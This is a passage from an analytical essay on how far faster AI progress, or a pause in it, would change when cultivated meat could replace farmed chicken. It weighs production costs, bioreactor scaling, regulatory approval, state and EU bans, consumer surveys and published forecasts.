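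At The Unjournal's workshop in May 2026, researchers and people from the industry forecast that cultivated chicken cells would cost between $1 and $100 a kilogram in 2036. Elliot Swartz of GFI said $25, his colleague Claire Bomkamp said $60, and Stefano Lattanzi, who runs the Italian company Bruno Cell, said $100. Swartz expected media to be cheap but was less sure about capital costs and how much each tank would produce. Numbers like these, from people who want the industry to succeed, make price parity with chicken within ten years look unlikely on current trends.

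### The price of chicken

Chicken is the hardest meat to undercut. In his interview with Patel, *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, Bollard said a chicken turns about two units of grain into one of meat, so a competitor has to beat "the price of grain times two, plus a few extra costs". His ratio compares dry feed with the weight of a live bird. Only about two-thirds of the bird is edible, so a kilogram of meat takes about three kilograms of feed. At the price Humbird used for soybean meal, $0.33 a kilogram, that feed costs about $1.

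Some advocates say instead that a chicken eats nine calories for every calorie of meat. That ratio and three kilograms of feed per kilogram of meat can both be right, because feed is dry and meat is mostly water. Farmers buy feed by weight, and three kilograms of it are cheap, even though the nine-to-one ratio sounds more wasteful.

A chicken's body also supplies its own oxygen, fights infection and regulates its temperature, all of which a cultivated meat plant has to pay for. Beef and some seafood cost much more to produce than chicken, so cultivated versions could reach price parity sooner. However, replacing beef would spare far fewer animals, because one cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as one chicken.

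### Which costs research can cut

Suppose AI helped researchers to solve the medium problem completely, so that amino acids and growth factors cost nothing. Suppose they then also found cells that doubled the output of the same plant. Starting from Humbird's estimate, a kilogram of cells would cost:

| Cost line | Humbird's estimate | Free medium | Free medium and double output |
|---|---|---|---|
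| Amino acids and sugar | $19 | $0 | $0 |
| Growth factors | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| Filters, energy and labour | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Tanks | $4 | $4 | $2 |
| Buildings and other equipment | $8 | $8 | $4 |
| Total | $37 | $15 | $9 |

The last column is optimistic. Doubling the output would mean growing about 220 grams of cells per litre, and Humbird calculated that a culture becomes too thick to stir well at about 260. The plant would also need more equipment to supply oxygen and separate the extra cells. Even under the column's optimistic assumptions, the cells would cost $9 a kilogram, about nine times as much as the feed for a kilogram of chicken. GFI's lower multiplier would reduce that by about $2.

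A 2026 model, *Cultivated meat: levers, bottlenecks, and where it lands*, starts from lower costs and finds a smaller gap. Its central estimate is that cultivated meat costs 2.4 times as much as conventional meat. Cells as efficient as the hamster cells that drug companies use would reduce this to 1.5 times, and medium at $0.20 a litre would reduce it to 1.6. Lower operating costs at large plants would reduce it only to 2.1. Research therefore matters more in this model than in Humbird's. But no single improvement closes the gap, and the savings from efficient cells and cheap medium overlap because both reduce spending on the medium.

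The $0.20 medium may already exist, since GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) says that several companies announced media at or below that price in 2025. If their media work as well as more expensive ones, the industry has already made much of the saving that AI research on media could offer. Any further saving depends more on the factory, and GFI says there are few reliable figures for equipment and building costs.

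Precision fermentation is in a better position. Microbes divide faster than animal cells and have tough walls, so they can stand rougher stirring in larger tanks. Detailed public cost analyses for food proteins are scarce, but Humbird fitted a curve to the prices of proteins that companies already make with engineered cells, from medicines to industrial enzymes:

log₁₀(price in dollars per kilogram) = 4.90 − 0.861 × log₁₀(tonnes produced a year).

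On this curve, a protein costs about $200 a kilogram at 1,000 tonnes a year, $29 at 10,000 tonnes and $4 at 100,000 tonnes. Cultivated cells are about a fifth protein, so at $22 a kilogram their protein costs more than $100 a kilogram. A new milk protein might not follow the curve, since some proteins may sell in large volumes because they were already cheap to make.

### Why large tanks behave differently

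Large tanks are much cheaper per litre than small ones. Humbird estimated the cost of an installed 1,000-litre tank at $774,000, or $774 a litre, and that of a 200,000-litre tank at $6.8 million, or $34 a litre. If animal cells grew as well in large tanks as in small ones, the obvious way to cut costs would be to build very large tanks.

Gas exchange is the main limit on the size of tanks for growing animal cells. Bubbles rising through the liquid bring in oxygen and carry away carbon dioxide. If engineers double every dimension of a tank, it holds eight times as much liquid but its cross-section is only four times as large, so each litre gets half as much gas at the same flow speed. They can't make up the difference by blowing gas through faster, because animal cells have no tough wall and violent bubbling kills them.

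Purer oxygen supplies more oxygen to the cells but doesn't remove the carbon dioxide they release, which is about one molecule for each molecule of oxygen they use. In Humbird's model, the build-up of carbon dioxide starts to limit growth at about 20,000 litres. Larger tanks also take longer to mix. Doubling a tank's diameter adds about 60% to the mixing time at the same stirring power per litre, and stirring harder damages the cells. Humbird found that the cheapest size was about 50,000 litres, because in larger tanks the loss of cells outweighed the saving on steel.

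AI could help engineers simulate the flow of gas and liquid, or find cells that tolerate more carbon dioxide. But a company would still have to test the result in a full-sized tank, where each run takes at least several days and the company could lose an expensive batch.

### From one plant to an industry

People discussing AI and cultivated meat sometimes say that supplying 0.3% of projected 2030 meat output would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's bioreactor capacity. The figures come from McKinsey's *Cultivated meat* (2021), which estimated that producing 1.5 million tonnes a year would take 220 to 440 million litres of tanks, and that drug companies had 10 to 20 million litres. McKinsey did not state the ratio itself, which ranges from 11 (220 divided by 20) to 44 (440 divided by 10).

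The 0.3% figure is 1.5 million tonnes divided by the 531 million tonnes of animal protein that McKinsey projected for 2030. The world eats about 365 million tonnes of meat a year, so 1.5 million tonnes would be about 0.4% of meat alone.

McKinsey's figures imply that each litre of tank capacity produces 3.4 to 6.8 kilograms a year, while Humbird's plant, with its improved cells, would produce about 10. At Humbird's rate, 1.5 million tonnes would need about 140 million litres, or 7 to 14 times the pharmaceutical capacity. Better cells could therefore cut the tank volume needed by roughly a third to two-thirds, but the industry would still be starting from very little. In April 2026 the largest cultivated meat plant was Vow's in Sydney, which had 35,000 litres according to GFI. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Cell-based disruption* (2021) quoted a GFI representative as saying that a single commercial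 factory would need about 2.3 million litres.

At Humbird's prices, producing 1.5 million tonnes of cultivated meat a year would take about 220 plants costing $72 billion. That is almost a thousand times the $73.9 million that cultivated meat and seafood companies raised in 2025, which was down from $139 million in 2024. Asterisk's *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?* compares the industry with solar power and concludes that success may take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars.

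The tanks can be built quickly. Vow's chief executive, George Peppou, told AgFunderNews that his company had its 20,000-litre tank running in under 14 weeks, for "well under $1 million". Humbird had assumed $1.5 million. But production tanks account for only $34 million of the $178 million in direct costs for his plant, so buying all 24 at $1 million each would cut those costs by about 6%.

Raising the money is harder. Most companies can't currently get the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that a dedicated plant costs, according to The Unjournal. Investors are likely to want to see one plant run profitably before they fund many more. McKinsey expected about three-quarters of the fall in costs to come from larger scale and better manufacturing, and about a quarter from research and development. If AI speeds up only the research, the pass-through is below one. But robots and rapid industrial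 growth after AGI could speed up the building too.

### Whether AI will also make farming cheaper

AI could also lower the cost of farmed meat. Breeders can use it to choose parent animals, and farms can use it to adjust feed, run machinery and spot disease. As Bollard explained to Patel, a farm that fits twice as many animals into a barn makes more money even if 10% more of them die. Monitoring that catches disease early would make crowding even more profitable.

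Chicken producers have little room left to cut costs. If better breeding cut the feed needed for a kilogram of live bird from 2 kilograms to 1.7, the farmer would save about 15 cents per kilogram of meat. That is small compared with the gap of several dollars between cultivated meat and chicken, but it would matter more once cultivated meat came close to price parity. In *Cultivated meat: levers, bottlenecks, and where it lands*, a fall of about a sixth in the price of conventional meat raises the cost of cultivated meat from 2.4 to 2.9 times the conventional price.

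Supporters of cultivated meat reply that it has a lower theoretical minimum cost. A chicken uses much of its feed to keep warm, move about and grow bones and feathers, so only about a third of the protein it eats ends up as edible meat. A process that wasted no protein would need a third as much, though a real one would waste some. Under Humbird's assumptions about soy, about half the protein in the beans would end up in the cells.

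This advantage saves little money because feed is cheap. Even a perfect process would save only about 67 cents on the feed for a kilogram of chicken. To match the price of chicken, a company would have to run its tanks and clean rooms for that amount plus what farmers spend on chicks, barns, labour and slaughter. The lower minimum cost shows that price parity is possible in principle, but not when companies could reach it.

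Shrimp sell for much more than chicken, so cultivated shrimp could match the price of farmed shrimp at a production cost far too high to compete with chicken. Cooks also wouldn't have to peel it. But shrimp farming is a younger industry than chicken farming and loses many animals to disease, so AI could do far more to reduce its costs. If better monitoring cuts those losses before cultivated shrimp is ready, faster AI progress could make farmed shrimp cheaper and increase the number farmed.

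## Approval, bans and buyers

A company that could produce cultivated chicken as cheaply as farmed chicken would still need regulators to approve it for sale, a place where selling it is legal, and customers who want it. These depend mostly on people's decisions, so faster research may do little to bring them about sooner.

### How a product gets cleared

In the United States, two agencies share responsibility for approving cultivated meat. *Upside Foods Inc versus Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (Brasher, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the process for Upside's chicken. The company first consulted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviewed the product's safety and wrote in November 2022 that it had "no questions". The Department of Agriculture (USDA) then approved the label and agreed to inspect the factory, as it does for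 ordinary poultry plants. The USDA gave its permission in June 2023, so the second stage alone took seven months. The FDA has no deadline for the first stage.

The European Union treats cultivated meat as a novel food. A company applies to the European Commission, and the EU's food safety authority has nine months to give a scientific opinion. The Commission then has seven months to put a draft approval to a committee of national officials. The two deadlines add up to 16 months, not counting any time the safety authority spends waiting for extra data it has requested. The French company Gourmey was the first to apply, in July 2024. More than two years later, Friedrich noted that the EU had not approved any cultivated meat for sale.

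Singapore approves products faster. It became the first country to approve cultivated meat, in December 2020, and its food agency aims to assess a product in about nine to twelve months once it has all the data. Vow, an Australian company, was selling cultivated quail in Singapore in 2024, more than a year before it could do so in Australia. Britain is trying to catch up, and cultivated meat could go on sale there in 2027, according to Species Unite's *Another US state bans cultivated meat* (2026).

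People in the industry care a great deal about these delays. At a 2026 conference of the Bezos Centre for Sustainable Protein, the chair of a panel asked the panellists whether they would choose fast-track approval, a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a large fall in the cost of growth medium. Most chose approval. They said it would bring in revenue, reassure investors and let them hear from customers, and that they had the least control over it. The panel was small, and a firm that can't yet sell anything will naturally want permission first. But their answer fits the industry's difficulty in raising money for factories, since few investors will pay for a plant whose product may not be legal to sell.

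### What AI can speed up

AI is well suited to preparing an application. It can review the literature, check a draft against a regulator's guidance, help design safety studies and work out which results regulators in several countries will accept. Better applications should lead to fewer requests for more data, which would save a lot of time in the EU.

AI does less to shorten the wait for test results and official decisions than to speed up the preparation of an application. If a regulator asks for a 90-day feeding study, the animals still have to eat the product for 90 days. Suppose a company needs a year to prepare an application and officials then take two years to decide. If AI cuts the preparation to three months, the product reaches the market nine months sooner, which saves a quarter of the original three years.

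Regulators could use AI too. The FDA said it completed its first AI-assisted scientific review in mid-2025, and Britain's Food Standards Agency has hired an AI firm to help staff process applications for new products. But an official usually has to sign the decision, and officials take more blame for approving a harmful food than for delaying a safe one. If AI also helps companies invent more products, the queue could grow even if each review takes less time. Friedrich complains that approvals have been delayed for years after reviewers had finished their work, and faster reviews would not fix that.

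### State and national bans

Cultivated meat with federal clearance still cannot be sold nationwide, because some states have banned it. News From The States' *Texas becomes seventh state to ban lab-grown meat* listed the first seven state bans, and Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2026) reported the eighth. Louisiana has since passed a ban that is not yet in force.

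| State | Year passed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2024 | No end date |
| Alabama | 2024 | No end date |
| Mississippi | 2025 | No end date |
| Montana | 2025 | No end date |
| Nebraska | 2025 | No end date |
| Indiana | 2025 | Two years |
| Texas | 2025 | September 2025 to September 2027 |
| South Dakota | 2026 | July 2026 to June 2031 |
| Louisiana | 2026 | Starts only if the US Supreme Court upholds such bans |

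More than a fifth of Americans live in the first eight states to ban lab-grown meat. Penalties range from fines to prison. In Texas, a seller could get up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Becomes Seventh State to Ban Lab-Grown Meat*. The Louisiana Legislature's *Cell Cultured Food Products Act* (2026) would impose fines of up to $500 a day but exempt research at the state's universities.

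Supporters of the bans mainly cite safety and the protection of farmers, and they are quite open about the second. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who has also called for limits on AI, said "We will save our beef" when he signed the first ban, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit*. A leading sponsor of the Texas law told colleagues that its goal was to protect the state's agriculture industry, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026) and its earlier announcement of the lawsuit. News From The States reported that the South Dakota lawmaker behind a proposed permanent ban spoke of the destruction of the livestock industry.

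South Dakota's governor, a rancher himself, vetoed a permanent ban on cell-cultured meat because he thought it was protectionist and likely to bring expensive lawsuits. He signed a five-year ban instead. The state's cattlemen's association supported him, partly because it feared that other places might retaliate against ordinary beef. Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill on labels and school meals, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026). Arizona lawmakers considered a ban with prison terms of up to 18 months but passed a labelling law instead.

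Legislators have also begun restricting dairy substitutes. Agri-Pulse's *Mississippi bans lab-grown dairy* describes a 2026 law against milk substitutes made from cultured animal cells. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Law in the States* (2026) explains that Louisiana's rules also cover precision fermentation, which uses microbes to make dairy proteins. Products containing these proteins must already carry a disclosure, and the state will ban their sale if the Supreme Court upholds bans on cultivated meat. Precision fermentation is more likely than cultivated meat to become cheap soon, so if laws like Louisiana's spread, they could do more harm in the short run than the meat bans.

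### The court cases

Upside sued Florida on two grounds, one of which was that federal poultry law overrides the state's ban. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2026. Federal law stops states from adding their own rules about a poultry plant's ingredients, premises or operations, but the judges held that Florida had banned a product without adding any such rules. They compared the ban to "state bans on foie gras and horsemeat", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026).

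That comparison is awkward for animal advocates, who campaigned for many of the foie gras bans. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. If courts took away states' power to ban foods, they might undo those laws along with Florida's.

Upside's other, narrower argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. Under this rule, a state may not discriminate against outside sellers to protect its own producers. The politicians' remarks about saving local farmers help Upside here. It may also help that no company makes cultivated meat in Florida, so the ban only keeps out companies from elsewhere. A federal judge let this claim go ahead in April 2025, and another did the same for a lawsuit against the Texas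 ban in January 2026.

Neither ruling strikes down a ban. DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026) quotes the Florida judge's warning that the evidence might eventually show no benefit to the state's farmers from the law, which would weaken Upside's case. A final Supreme Court ruling could take years. If the states won there, Louisiana's bans would also take effect, and other states would have less reason to fear lawsuits.

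### Europe's voting rule

Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat, and Romania's Senate has voted for a ban. Italy's government said it was defending farmers and the country's food traditions. France and Austria have called for a moratorium or stricter regulation. These measures make little difference to shoppers yet because the EU has not approved any cultivated meat for sale. The EU has also reserved words such as "chicken", "beef" and "bacon" for animal meat, though plant-based and cultivated products may still use "burger" and "sausage".

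Opponents could make EU approval harder. Many EU decisions need a qualified majority, and four or more countries can block a proposal if they have more than 35% of the EU's population. Italy, Hungary, Romania, France and Austria together have nearly 37%, but without Austria they would fall just short. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against a proposal, so a few undecided governments could also help the opponents.

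A blocking minority can only stop a proposal, so these five countries could not ban cultivated meat across the EU. An EU-wide ban would need a qualified majority, and countries that wanted to sell cultivated meat could block it in the same way.

Five countries might not be able to stop an approval either. If national officials reach no clear majority for or against the draft, it can go to an appeal committee, and if that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission may approve the product itself. It has often done so with genetically modified crops. Once the EU had approved a product, a company could argue in court that Italy's ban breaks single-market rules. Opponents can therefore probably delay sales for several years, but they would struggle to keep a cheap product out of Europe permanently.

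### What people say they would eat

Survey results vary widely depending on how researchers ask the question. In *A Survey of Consumer Perceptions of Plant-Based and Clean Meat in the USA, India, and China*, Bryant, Szejda and colleagues (2019) questioned 3,030 people. About 30% of Americans said they were very or extremely likely to buy cultivated meat, compared with 49% of Indians and 59% of Chinese people. However, respondents did not have to choose it over anything else, and people can like the idea of a new food without being willing to give up what they already eat.

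When people have to choose, far fewer pick cultivated meat. In *If you build it, will they eat it?*, Slade (2018) offered 533 Canadians a hypothetical choice of burgers and told them they all tasted the same. At equal prices, 65% chose beef, 21% chose plant-based and 11% chose cultivated. In *Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives*, Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2020) gave more than 1,800 Americans a similar choice. Among those who chose one of the products, 72% chose farmed beef and 5% chose cultivated meat. Farmed beef would have kept most of the market even if the alternatives had cost half as much.

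These results weaken step 3 of the argument against a pause, which assumes that people will switch once the product is good and cheap. They are not decisive, because hardly any of the respondents had seen or eaten cultivated meat, and their choices involved no real money. People might well change their minds after a friend served it to them a few times.

A tasting experiment gives some support to that hope. Rolland, Markus and Post (2020), in *The effect of information content on acceptance of cultured meat in a tasting context*, served 193 Dutch people two pieces of burger, one labelled as cultured. Both were ordinary beef. Everyone ate the "cultured" piece, and on average they rated it tastier than the other. More than half said they would pay extra for cultured meat. But people who agree to taste cultured meat are probably keener on it than most shoppers, and Post co-founded the cultivated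 meat company Mosa Meat.

Blind tastings of real cultivated meat are scarce and come mostly from companies that sell it. They can show that the flavour is right, but not whether people would choose the meat once they saw the label. The burger choices suggest that many people refuse cultivated meat even when they believe it tastes the same.

Optimists reply that most shoppers will take the cheaper of two identical packets. That may be true, but labelling laws mean the packets won't be identical. Arizona requires the words "cell-cultivated" or "cell-cultured", and Louisiana requires a disclosure in at least 30-point type. Canteens might care less about labels and more about cost, and diners often don't ask where a canteen's chicken came from, but Ohio has banned its schools and universities from buying cultivated meat.

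Distrust of the technology seems to matter more than unfamiliarity with the food. A recent meta-analysis found that people who dislike new food technologies in general were much more likely to reject cultivated meat. Piotr Rzymski, a Polish environmental health researcher, said in FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat: Is the safety evidence strong enough?* (2026) that safety worries, justified or not, would be among the main influences on consumers. No study has found harm, but there is little long-term evidence. If AI brought dozens of products to supermarkets within a year or two, critics could say companies were pushing them on people before anyone knew the effects. Genetically modified food has met similar lasting resistance despite a good safety record.

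Nearly all of this concerns cultivated meat. Plant-based products face fewer bans and less suspicion, and twice as many Canadians chose the plant-based burger as the cultivated one. Using AI to make plant-based food much tastier might therefore spare more animals than using it to make cultivated meat cheaper.

### Halal certification

Many of the world's roughly two billion Muslims will buy only halal meat. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, ruled in Doha that Muslims may eat cultivated meat if it meets certain conditions. Companies' current processes do not meet those conditions, and scholars from different schools of Islamic law still disagree.

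Islamic law generally treats flesh cut from a living animal as carrion, so growing meat from a biopsy of a live cow is a problem. Cells from a pig are forbidden. Blood is also forbidden, which is an objection to growing cells in a medium containing calf serum. Serum-free media would remove that objection.

If a company built its process around a cell line from an animal that was not slaughtered according to religious rules, it would have to start a new line, adjust the medium and probably return to the regulator to correct this later. AI could help with the technical work, but religious scholars would still have to examine the result, and buyers would have to trust them. Advocates could start talking to scholars and buyers before AI improves.

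### What happens if AI makes people richer

People usually eat more meat as they get richer, especially in poor countries. According to CSG Midwest, the United Nations expects the world to eat 13% more meat in 2032 than at the start of the decade, without assuming an AI boom. If a 1% rise in income raises meat eating by 0.5%, and AI doubled everyone's income, people would eat about 41% more meat. The increase would be smaller in rich countries, where many people already eat as much meat as they want.

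Wealth would also weaken a cheap alternative's main selling point, its price. A household that earns $60,000 and spends $1,500 a year on meat would save 1.25% of its income by switching to an alternative at half the price. If the same household earned $600,000 and ate the same amount, it would save about 0.13%, and might not bother to switch. Price parity would then matter much less than taste, habit and what people think of the product.

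Richer people can also afford to act on their concern for animals, and a country that no longer worried about food prices might pass stricter farming laws. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. But if incomes rose several years before good alternatives were ready, farmers would probably build more sheds to meet the demand, which would give more people a stake in keeping farms open. A pause would delay that growth in meat eating as well as any benefit from AI to alternative proteins, but the argument against a pause is based only on the lost benefit.

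### Reasons to expect the barriers to fall

Some optimists think the large meat companies will end up supporting cultivated meat. These companies mostly process and sell meat, while farmers own many of the barns, so the companies have less to lose from a change of technology. Cultivated meat has a lower theoretical minimum cost, and it would also let a company adjust its output quickly, avoid losses from bird flu and use patents to keep out competitors. Tyson and Cargill, two of the biggest American meat companies, have both invested in Upside. Farmers, whom the politicians behind the bans say they are protecting, have more to fear.

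States would also lose more by banning cultivated meat once people wanted to buy it. A governor who signs a ban today takes away a product that almost no voters have tried. If cultivated chicken were cheap and popular in California, a state that banned it would give up factories, jobs and tax revenue, and national food companies would complain about having to keep separate supplies. Governments might then find it easier to subsidize farmers than to keep the ban. The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, when lawmakers will have to decide whether to renew them.

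This is a good reason to doubt that bans will last forever, but cheap products could also make farmers fight harder. Farmers may have felt little urgency about a competitor that sells a few thousand dollars' worth of food. AI could help companies find persuasive advertisements for cultivated meat, but the conventional meat industry, which has far more money, could use the same tools.

A deeper objection is that advanced AI could change the conditions behind all these barriers. If AI could do nearly every job better than people, it might replace the officials who review applications and disrupt the politics that produced the bans. On this view, it makes little sense to assume that such an AI would invent a perfect substitute for chicken but leave the Texas legislature unchanged. That could be right, particularly if superintelligence soon followed AGI. But people might insist on human officials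 for a long time, and they might still want the food they grew up with, however rich they became.

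## Estimates of the overall speed-up

Cheap alternative proteins depend on research, factories, regulators and buyers, and AI is unlikely to speed all of these up equally. Suppose that without further progress in AI, cultivated meat would take 20 years to replace most farmed chicken: eight years for research, five to build factories, four for regulatory approval and three for shoppers to switch. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how long each stage would really take.

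If each stage starts only when the one before it ends, the total time in years is

T = 8/r + 5/b + 4/a + 3/u,

where r, b, a and u are the factors by which AI speeds up research, building, approval and uptake. A factor of 1 means no help.

| Effect of AI | Total years | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Research twice as fast | 16 | 4 |
| Research ten times as fast | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Instant research | 12 | 8 |
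| Research ten times as fast, building time halved | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Research ten times as fast, everything else twice as fast | 6.8 | 13.2 |

Doubling the speed of research saves four years, but going from ten times faster to instant saves less than ten months. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. Once research is ten times faster, halving the building time saves about three times as much time as making research instant.

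Even a tenfold speed-up may be too much to expect. The relevant animal cells take roughly 20 to 70 hours to divide. Optimists consider that quick, because an automated laboratory could test many ideas in parallel and start again within days. But growing one cell into a thousand takes ten rounds of division, or between 8 and 29 days, and using AI to plan the experiment better would not shorten that time.

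Some optimists think construction could speed up too, with companies building many production plants at once and finishing within about two years of having a good design. That would bring the total to 9.8 years. It would probably require an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and more robots, though those robots could also build chicken sheds. *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* suggests that farming may also change little before such an explosion, because it uses less mental labour than almost any other industry.

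Companies can also seek approval while they build. Those two stages then take five years instead of nine, and the whole path takes 16. Making research ten times faster cuts that total to 8.8 years. The saving is still 7.2 years, but it is a larger share of the path. Halving the building time saves only one year instead of 2.5, because the company would still be waiting for approval when the factory was finished. But investors are reluctant to pay for a plant before approval, so the stages tend to happen in sequence.

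### What a pause does to the example

A pause can delay cultivated meat by nearly as long as the pause itself, even though research is only part of the path. Suppose AI is ready now to make research ten times faster, and governments impose a one-year pause that removes all of this help. During that year researchers do one of their eight years of work at the ordinary speed. The other seven take 0.7 years once the pause ends. Cultivated meat then replaces most chicken after 13.7 years instead of 12.8, a delay of 0.9 years, so the pass-through is 0.9.

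For a pause that falls within the research stage, the pass-through is 1 − 1/r. If AI would have doubled the speed of research, the pass-through is 0.5, and if AI would have made research 25% faster, it is 0.2. The lengths of the other stages don't affect this figure, because those stages come later and take the same time with or without a pause. This helps the argument against a pause, provided that AI would make research much faster and that a pause would prevent that speed-up.

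Even a very long pause could delay the product by no more than 7.2 years, because researchers would have finished without AI's help after eight years. If the research is already good enough and companies are waiting for money or permission, slower research would not delay the product at all.

### Where AI helps now

The best published assessment of the separate stages is *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for Rethink Priorities by Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), which looks only at the next five years. They considered whether AI could help with each of nine obstacles in that time if AGI does not arrive. They answered yes for three research problems: designing cells and media, making the biology work in larger tanks, and matching the taste and texture of meat. They expected partial help with running plants profitably and with regulation. They leaned towards no on political bans, funding and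 the cost of infrastructure, and were unsure about consumers.

These are informed judgements, based on published work, a conference and interviews with five people in the field. They fit the example well, with a large r and much smaller values for the other factors. But Moulange and McAuliffe found that cultivated meat companies use AI far less than they could. They found no published case of such a company using AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, or similar advanced tools, though companies may be using them without saying so. Some firms have started to use AI, such as Gourmey, which worked with DeepLife on a "digital twin" of bird cells, a computer model for testing changes before paying for a real experiment.

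Moulange and McAuliffe blame the slow adoption on scarce data, secrecy, lack of money and a small workforce. A better frontier model would not fix most of these problems. It might reduce the need for specialist staff, which they expect AI agents and automated laboratories to do. So r depends on what companies do with AI as well as on how capable it is. Their forecast stops at five years because over a longer period there is a non-trivial chance of transformative AI, a loose term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

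### The published odds

Forecasters who look further ahead have mostly published the probability that some outcome will happen. The pass-through depends on how much sooner it would happen because of the AI. Calculating that speed-up requires two dates, one with the AI and one without it, and none of the estimates below includes both.

The most detailed attempt is a March 2026 forum post on what would have to be true for AGI to "solve" cultivated meat. It gave example odds of 95% that AGI solves the science, 85% that manufacturing becomes affordable at scale, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the product. Multiplied together, these come to about 11%. The post said the numbers were not a prediction, so quoting 11% as a forecast misuses it. It also listed two conditions without odds: that somebody directs AGI at the problem, and that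 everything happens soon enough to help animals.

In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog guessed that there is an 80% chance that people will develop meat without animal suffering and a 70% chance that it would then displace factory farming, which gives a 56% chance of both. He put the chance that factory farming eventually ends by any route at perhaps 60%. These figures imply only about a 9% chance that something else, such as a change in people's morals, will end factory farming if cultivated meat does not.

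In *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a reply to him, a forum writer called Hazo accepted the 80% but reduced the 70% to 40%, which gives the 32% estimate. Hazo expects advanced AI to make both kinds of meat so cheap that people will buy whichever they prefer. Since many people want food that seems natural, Hazo sees no reason to assume that people would prefer cultivated meat.

In another post, written for the forum's debate week on AGI and animals, the author estimated a more than 20% chance that AI would produce a workable technical plan within about 15 years for cultivated meat as good as conventional meat on price, taste and convenience. The author expected that building factories and attracting buyers would still be problems.

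The forum commenter put Matt Reardon's confidence at 99%. Reardon gave his reasons in a comment on the Bentham's Bulldog essay, arguing that a civilisation able to settle other stars would have far better uses for matter and energy than making planets habitable for people who eat meat. Keeping the farms, he wrote, would take "a pathological obsession with maintaining traditions". This is a good argument that chicken farming won't spread to distant galaxies, but it is weaker when applied to Earth over the next 30 years, the period that matters most for judging the harm a pause would do.

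| Source | Estimate | Chance of what | Assuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 post | 11%, as an example | Five obstacles to cultivated meat all fall | AGI arrives and institutions persist |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 56% | Cultivated meat displaces factory farming, at any date | Nothing stated about AI |
| Hazo | 32% | Most meat comes from cultivation or a similar method | Transformative AI arrives and people go on existing |
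| Debate week post | Over 20% | AI delivers a technical plan within about 15 years | Nothing further |
| Matt Reardon | About 99%, according to a commenter | AI ends factory farming | Advanced AI arrives |

These numbers are chances of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The debate week figure has a deadline and includes the chance that AI does not get that far in time, so it can be lower than Hazo's 80% for development and still be consistent with it. Hazo's 32% is the chance that cultivated meat and similar products make up most of the meat people eat, which might not reduce the number of farmed animals. If people ate twice as much meat as now and 51% of it was cultivated, farms would still produce 98% as much meat as they do today.

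Some of the figures cited in this debate are even less relevant to the size of the speed-up. *Factory farming in a cosmic future* gives about a 75% chance that factory farms in space will become technically and commercially feasible if humans settle there. Someone could accept that figure and still agree with Reardon that nobody would bother to build them.

The estimates are closer on technology than they seem. In the March post, the example odds for science and manufacturing multiply to 81%, almost exactly the figure that Bentham's Bulldog and Hazo use for developing the product. The estimates differ on the chance of success once a working product can be made cheaply, which is 70% for Bentham's Bulldog, 40% for Hazo and 14% in the March example. Even if AI made the technology certain, the overall chance of success would rise only from 56% to 70% for Bentham's Bulldog, from 32% to 40% for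 Hazo and from 11% to 14% in the March example.

### Problems with multiplying

Multiplying many probabilities together nearly always gives a small number, which makes any plan with enough steps look hopeless. The calculation is correct if the steps are independent, or if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have. Bentham's Bulldog and Hazo meet the second condition, since both ask how likely people are to switch once the meat exists. The March post treated its five steps as roughly independent, which its author admitted was imperfect.

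The imperfection could be large. With the same five odds, the chance that every step succeeds could be anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on how the steps are linked. It can't exceed 40% because that is the chance that the least likely step succeeds.

To see how much a link between the steps can matter, suppose AI has an even chance of transforming government and culture. The chances of success with regulators, politics and consumers are 90%, 75% and 90% if it does, and 10%, 5% and 50% if it doesn't. The averages are still the post's 50%, 40% and 70%, but the chance that all three steps succeed is about 30% instead of 14%. For all five steps, the chance rises from 11% to about 25%.

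Links can also lower the overall probability. If cheap cultivated meat makes farmers lobby harder, success in manufacturing makes political success less likely. The March post says that allowing for links in both directions would not obviously produce a high overall probability. That seems fair, but it also means the 11% estimate isn't very reliable.

The multiplication works worst for bans, because legislators can repeatedly pass and repeal them. If a state with a ban has a 5% chance of repealing it each year, the chance of repeal is 40% within ten years and 79% within thirty, so a single probability that opposition eases means little without a date. States may also pass new bans after repealing old ones. If states without a ban had the same 5% chance of passing one each year, about half of all states would have a ban at any given time in the long run.

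Success can also be partial. If cultivated meat sold well in California and Singapore but stayed illegal in Texas and Italy, it would fail one of the post's tests but could still spare a very large number of animals. To estimate how much a pause would harm animals, it would be more useful to forecast alternatives' share of the meat market in each year, with and without the AI that a pause would stop.

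### Whether ordinary politics would survive AGI

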